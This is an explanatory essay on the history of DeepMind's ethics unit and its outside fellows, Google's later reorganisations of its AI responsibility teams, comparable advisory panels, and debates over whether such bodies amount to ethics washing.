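Google was reorganizing its own ethics staff at the same time. Early in 2024, Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that the company had split up its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 people after its founder, Jen Gennai, suddenly left her role as its leader. Nine in ten of its members moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and is part of the global affairs division.

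That April Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The decision makes sense, because people who look for faults in a model can do more if they see it early. The move also makes the unit harder to trace, because from then on Google DeepMind's responsibility staff included people whose work had begun at Google and had no connection with the London unit of 2017.

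### The move to global affairs

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet. According to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), employees wondered whether Google was completing a transfer of power from London to its Californian headquarters.

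Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move an "AI responsibility" team out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits the story to Erin Woo, who had reviewed the internal email announcing the change. The team of about 90 tested Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

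Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarised the objections the Journal had found among staff. They feared for the independence of their research, and expected to see less of the work of the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, so they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to move to research teams that were staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused. Google replied that many of its teams worked on safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

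Google has a reasonable case for separating the people who test a model from those who build it, since a tester who reports to a developer may come under pressure to approve a launch. It is less clear why the testers should join the lobbyists in global affairs, who have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. A team that finds serious faults in those products will make that job harder. Trust and safety had been in the same division since at least 2024, so the arrangement was not new. But Pichai had justified the 2024 transfer by the need to be close to the models, and the staff objected in 2026 because they were about to lose that closeness. Google did not address this point in its reply.

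DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the reorganisation to early September. No later report seems to confirm that the team moved on schedule, but nothing suggests that Google changed its plans, so the move probably took effect that month. The descriptions of the team and its complaints all come from the Journal's story, so their repetition in other outlets adds little evidence.

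### Closed or absorbed?

One reading is that DeepMind quietly wound the unit down. Its web page, joint leadership and fellows all disappeared from the company's public accounts of its work, and its main champion among the founders left. The other is that the company absorbed the unit and expanded its work. Ethicists joined project teams and a review committee, and by 2026 the responsibility team alone was more than ten times the size of the unit at its launch.

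That comparison of size is weak. No public source shows that any of the unit's eight original staff joined the team of 90, and testing models for nuclear or biological risks was not one of the unit's aims. The closest link is the research on chatbots and their users, because the Ethics Research Team had also advertised for people to study how humans interact with AI systems. But many companies study that, and one shared topic isn't enough to call the larger team the unit's successor.

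The second reading still better describes what happened to the unit's first aim. In 2022 DeepMind was doing more to build ethics into its research than it had promised in 2017, when the unit had no stated role in approving projects. The second aim fared worse, because a committee of employees that met every two weeks gave people outside the company very little to inspect compared with the earlier public debate, open research and grants to outsiders.

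Google returned to the public side of the work on 16 September 2026, when it launched the DeepMind Institute within weeks of the planned move to global affairs. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, described the institute as a forum on what AGI will do to society. Legg edits it and leads it with Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive who had been one of the unit's fellows. Its first essays covered economic policy, the monitoring of AI systems' written reasoning, and which changes to society people should want. The last was by Stephen Cave, who directs the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which The Verge had listed among the unit's partners in 2017.

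The DeepMind Institute describes itself as a platform for essays that do not represent Google's official view. It has taken up several of the unit's themes and lets outside authors write about them. So far it has not announced grants, citizens' juries or any role in reviewing Google's models.

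## The six fellows and the case for and against outside advisers

James Manyika, who now helps lead the DeepMind Institute, first advised DeepMind from outside. In October 2017, while he worked for the consultancy McKinsey, DeepMind named him one of the unit's six fellows. Legassick and Harding called the fellows "a respected group of independent thinkers". There is little reason to doubt their independence at the time, but it is much less clear that they had the access or authority to use it.

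### Who they were

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was best known for arguing that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Diane Coyle, then a professor of economics at Manchester, had spent eight years on Britain's Competition Commission and four as vice-chair of the BBC Trust. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, had led work on AI's effects on society in the Obama White House, according to Princeton University's *Felten confirmed as member of U.S. Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Christiana Figueres had run the United Nations climate negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement. James Manyika chaired the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, and Jeffrey Sachs was an economist and senior UN adviser. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017)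 named all six but wrongly called Bostrom a physicist.

The group was strong on economics, which Coyle, Sachs and Manyika all worked on, and Felten knew both privacy and government. But none of the six was known mainly for work on discrimination by algorithms, the subject of the Angwin study that the launch post had praised. DeepMind also chose nobody from a patients' group, though the Royal Free ruling had come only a few months earlier. It had promised "the inclusion of many voices", but all six fellows were very senior.

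### What they agreed to do

Wired UK's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* gives the fullest account of the fellows' terms. They were unpaid and did not sign non-disclosure agreements. Coyle said her role was to review research as an academic would, join workshops and give feedback. "I can say what I like about anything, anywhere," she said.

DeepMind said the fellows would help provide "oversight, critical feedback and guidance for our research strategy and work program", according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. At most, this was oversight of the unit's research, not of DeepMind's products. No published description of the role includes access to DeepMind's internal projects, the power to block a decision or the task of publishing a joint report.

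That makes the lack of a non-disclosure agreement less impressive than it sounds. A company mostly needs such agreements from people who see confidential work. If the fellows saw only research that the unit intended to publish, DeepMind gave up very little by letting them talk about it.

### The fellows' own case

Coyle told Wired UK that people could be "too cynical" about the company's motives, that she thought DeepMind was sincere, and that the world would be better off if many more companies did the same. DeepMind's sincerity doesn't answer the Nuffield Council's objection, which already allowed for it. Her better argument was that universities and most research funding reward people for staying within one discipline, which makes it hard to start work that needs economists, philosophers and computer scientists together. A company can simply hire them or invite them to a workshop.

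Bostrom thought DeepMind deserved applause for exposing itself to "a larger set of critical economic and ethical perspectives". He said it would be worrying if the only voice on these questions belonged to a company, a government or "some nutty academic", but that fortunately there were many voices. He added that over time people should pay more attention to those who produced useful research.

Bostrom's argument depends on the other voices staying separate from DeepMind's, and the company's grants to universities made that less certain. Coyle and Bostrom were both speaking at the launch, so they were describing what they hoped the fellowship would be.

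### After the launch

Almost no public evidence shows what came of those hopes. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *Diane Coyle full CV* (2024) is 14 pages long and lists advisory posts going back decades, but not the DeepMind fellowship. It does list a research grant from Meta, Facebook's parent company, so Coyle was presumably not trying to hide her links with technology companies. She may have left the fellowship out because it was unpaid and involved little work.

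Coyle's CV includes some work on the unit's themes, such as a 2020 article in *Science*, written with Adrian Weller, about explaining machine learning, but it does not connect this work to DeepMind. In August 2017, before the unit opened, she had already lectured on how the decisions of AIs, humans and rats compare, so her 2019 paper on the subject may not have come out of the fellowship.

Her later career counts in favour of her independence, since she worked with two public bodies that were unlikely to help Google. In 2018 she joined the British government's Digital Competition Expert Panel, which recommended tougher rules for the largest online platforms, and she later advised the Competition and Markets Authority.

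A year after the launch, Felten joined the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes. The board's *Edward W. Felten* gives his term as October 2018 to January 2025. He may have had to give up the fellowship to take the job, but no public record seems to show whether he did.

There is one short mention of Manyika as a fellow, in an undated biography from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which includes "a fellow of DeepMind" in a long list of his honours. This presumably means the unit's fellowship, though the biography gives no dates or duties.

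DeepMind appears never to have said how often the fellows met, what they advised or when they stopped. It credited them with only one piece of work, helping to write the unit's five principles before the launch. Bostrom, Figueres or Sachs may have described the arrangement in an interview or a book.

### Manyika's move to Google

By September 2022 Manyika was Google's senior vice president of technology and society, responsible for assessing the effects of the company's technology. Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, reported that Manyika thought Google could have handled its 2020 firing of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, differently. His title has since expanded to include the research division and Google Labs, which develops experimental products, according to Google's *James Manyika*. ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a biography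 from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists him as a president of Google and Alphabet.

DeepMind had presented him as an independent adviser, but he is now a senior executive of its owner, so his present work can't count as outside scrutiny. His move doesn't show that he lacked independence in 2017. He took the job more than four years after the launch, and people who advise companies on a subject are obvious candidates to run it for them. The Gebru case also shows an advantage of unpaid outsiders. They see less than employees do, but they had less to lose by criticising Google, which could not sack them.

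### Three other panels

DeepMind and Google tried three other ways of getting advice on ethics in the same decade. They make the fellows' terms easier to judge.

| | The unit's fellows | 2014 ethics board | Independent Reviewers | Google's 2019 council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chose them** | DeepMind | Not published | DeepMind, which kept the final say on new members | Google |
| **What they could see** | Research the unit showed them | Unknown | DeepMind Health's systems and staff | Never settled in public |
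| **What they published** | No known joint work | Nothing | Two annual reports | Nothing |
| **Power** | Advice | Reportedly, control of any AGI | Advice, with money to hire experts | Advice |
| **How it ended** | No announcement | No announcement | Wound up when Google took over DeepMind Health | Google dissolved it after nine days |

#### The 2014 ethics board

On paper, the secret board was by far the most powerful. DeepMind and Google signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the acquisition, according to the news site 9to5Google, which cited a report in the magazine *1843* based on a person familiar with the deal. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. All three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be on the board. Suleyman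 told Wired UK that it also had "some external representation" and had been "reasonably successful", but did not say what it had achieved.

The founders evidently did not think the agreement was enough, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. Ajay Pal Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on the talks. DeepMind's leaders had proposed a partial spin-out, or a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. They reportedly argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they were trying to build. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman described the plan as a "global interest company" with independent trustees. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives.

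It isn't clear whether that board replaced the one from 2014 or sat alongside it. Either way, the failed talks are a reason to doubt that the original agreement protected DeepMind as much as *1843*'s source believed. If the founders already had secure legal control over AGI, they had less need of a new structure. But the agreement may have been sound and covered only AGI, leaving Google in charge of everything DeepMind made before AGI.

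#### The Independent Reviewers

DeepMind's health business had much better outside scrutiny than the unit did. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) described terms that its chair, Julian Huppert, called "very unusual and brave" for a company. Reviewers had broad access, signed no non-disclosure agreements, and could commission outside experts they chose at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year.

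They used these powers for their first report, in 2017, hiring a lawyer to examine the Royal Free arrangement and commissioning a security audit. The audit found some minor weaknesses, which DeepMind Health then dealt with. They also recommended that DeepMind Health publish all future public-sector contracts, and it put its agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil online.

The second report set out 12 principles for health technology companies, including one against making excessive profits from the public sector, and DeepMind Health agreed to let the reviewers judge it by them each year. DeepMind Health paid members of its patient group in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which the reviewers thought unfair to the poorest participants, who needed cash. They also complained that the company had still not explained its relationship with Google to the public. They had pointed this out the year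 before, but they could only embarrass the company with public criticism, not force it to act.

Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments published by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to copy it. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said DeepMind had wanted people "who could be angry and critical". Oddly, DeepMind did not use this model for the unit's fellows three months later, despite being so pleased with it. Part of the explanation may be that a panel covering one business with a handful of hospital contracts is easier to run than one covering all of DeepMind.

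The reviewers had their own weaknesses. Quartz reported in 2017 that, even with access to staff and systems, they did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. They started out unpaid, as a sign of independence, but decided that this could not last as the work grew more complex, and agreed an honorarium of £6,157 a year. An appointment panel of the chair and somebody from DeepMind would propose new candidates, and Suleyman, the company's head of applied AI, whose division they were reviewing, would make the final decision. One reviewer, Matthew Taylor, was also chief executive of the RSA, which ran the citizens' jury that DeepMind funded. There is no sign that this affected the reviewers' reports, but it shows how small the circle of outside advisers was.

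The panel that reviewed DeepMind Health had asked for clarity about Google's role. When Google took over the business in late 2018, BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, a trade association's copy of a news report, reported that the panel would be wound up. The reason given was that the panel had been a governance structure for a British company, whereas the health team would now be part of something global, though a wider reach would seem to call for more scrutiny.

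#### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) listed eight members, including the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times that year to consider Google's hardest questions, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

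One person turned down the invitation within a week, according to Time. Others objected to James over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that almost a thousand Google staff, academics and others in the industry had signed a protest letter. On 4 April Google ended the council, apparently before it had met, and promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

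Even if Google had consulted its staff before choosing the members, it would have had to choose between a politically broad panel, which would include people some employees couldn't accept, and a panel that agreed with its staff. DeepMind's fellows caused no such row. They were less divisive and had no stated role in decisions about products, so there was less to fight over.

### Was it ethics washing?

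"Ethics washing" is the charge that a company uses ethics bodies to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing what it does. In an influential version of the argument, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner worried that voluntary ethics was becoming a soft alternative to law. He proposed minimum conditions for taking such efforts seriously, including regular outside participation and independent oversight. Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, went further in The Intercept in 2019, arguing that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legally binding limits. *Owning Ethics* (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, studied the people responsible for ethics inside technology companies and argued that their work tends to take on the industry's habits, such as its faith in technical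 fixes, even when they are sincere.

These arguments concern the industry as a whole, and applying them to a particular unit takes more evidence. By Wagner's conditions, the fellows gave DeepMind some outside participation but not independent oversight. The Independent Reviewers came closer, though DeepMind paid their costs and approved their successors.

The claim about avoiding regulation is harder to support. Public alternatives were under discussion when the unit opened. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recalled that a parliamentary committee had proposed a standing commission on AI a year earlier, and that the government had pointed in reply to work already under way at the Royal Society. The Conservatives had also promised a data ethics commission in their 2017 manifesto. The Council suspected that ministers would welcome "others doing the heavy lifting", which suggests how a voluntary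 body can delay regulation without anyone intending it. Any delay in this case must have been short, because the government announced its own advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation that November. There is no sign that DeepMind used its fellows to argue against a law.

A milder form of the charge seems fair. DeepMind told the public that six eminent people would help provide oversight, and newspapers reported their names. But it gave them no published means of overseeing anything beyond the unit's own research programme, and did not report what they advised. The company benefited from their reputations at the launch whether or not it later listened to them.

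The best argument for outside advisers comes from work that, as far as anyone can tell, did not involve the fellows. When DeepMind was deciding how to release AlphaFold, outside biologists persuaded it to keep the low-confidence predictions. They knew something the company did not, and DeepMind consulted them before the decision was final. Suleyman told Wired UK in 2017 that he wanted anthropologists, sociologists and experts on bias to work directly with DeepMind's researchers and software teams, because engineers would not learn the same things from reading a paper written elsewhere. That is a good argument for hiring such people, but it also implies that six busy outsiders who came to occasional workshops would be too distant from the work to have much influence. Google's staff worried about the same kind of distance in 2026, when, as DIGITIMES reported, the company moved its responsibility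 team into global affairs.

Harding later argued in *AI Needs You* (2024) that democratic institutions should decide how societies use AI. One of her main examples is the British committee on fertility treatment and embryo research that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the 1980s. The government appointed the committee, which published a report proposing a 14-day limit on research on human embryos, and Parliament made that limit law. Some of DeepMind's fellows could have served on such a committee, but only a government could have given them that kind of authority.
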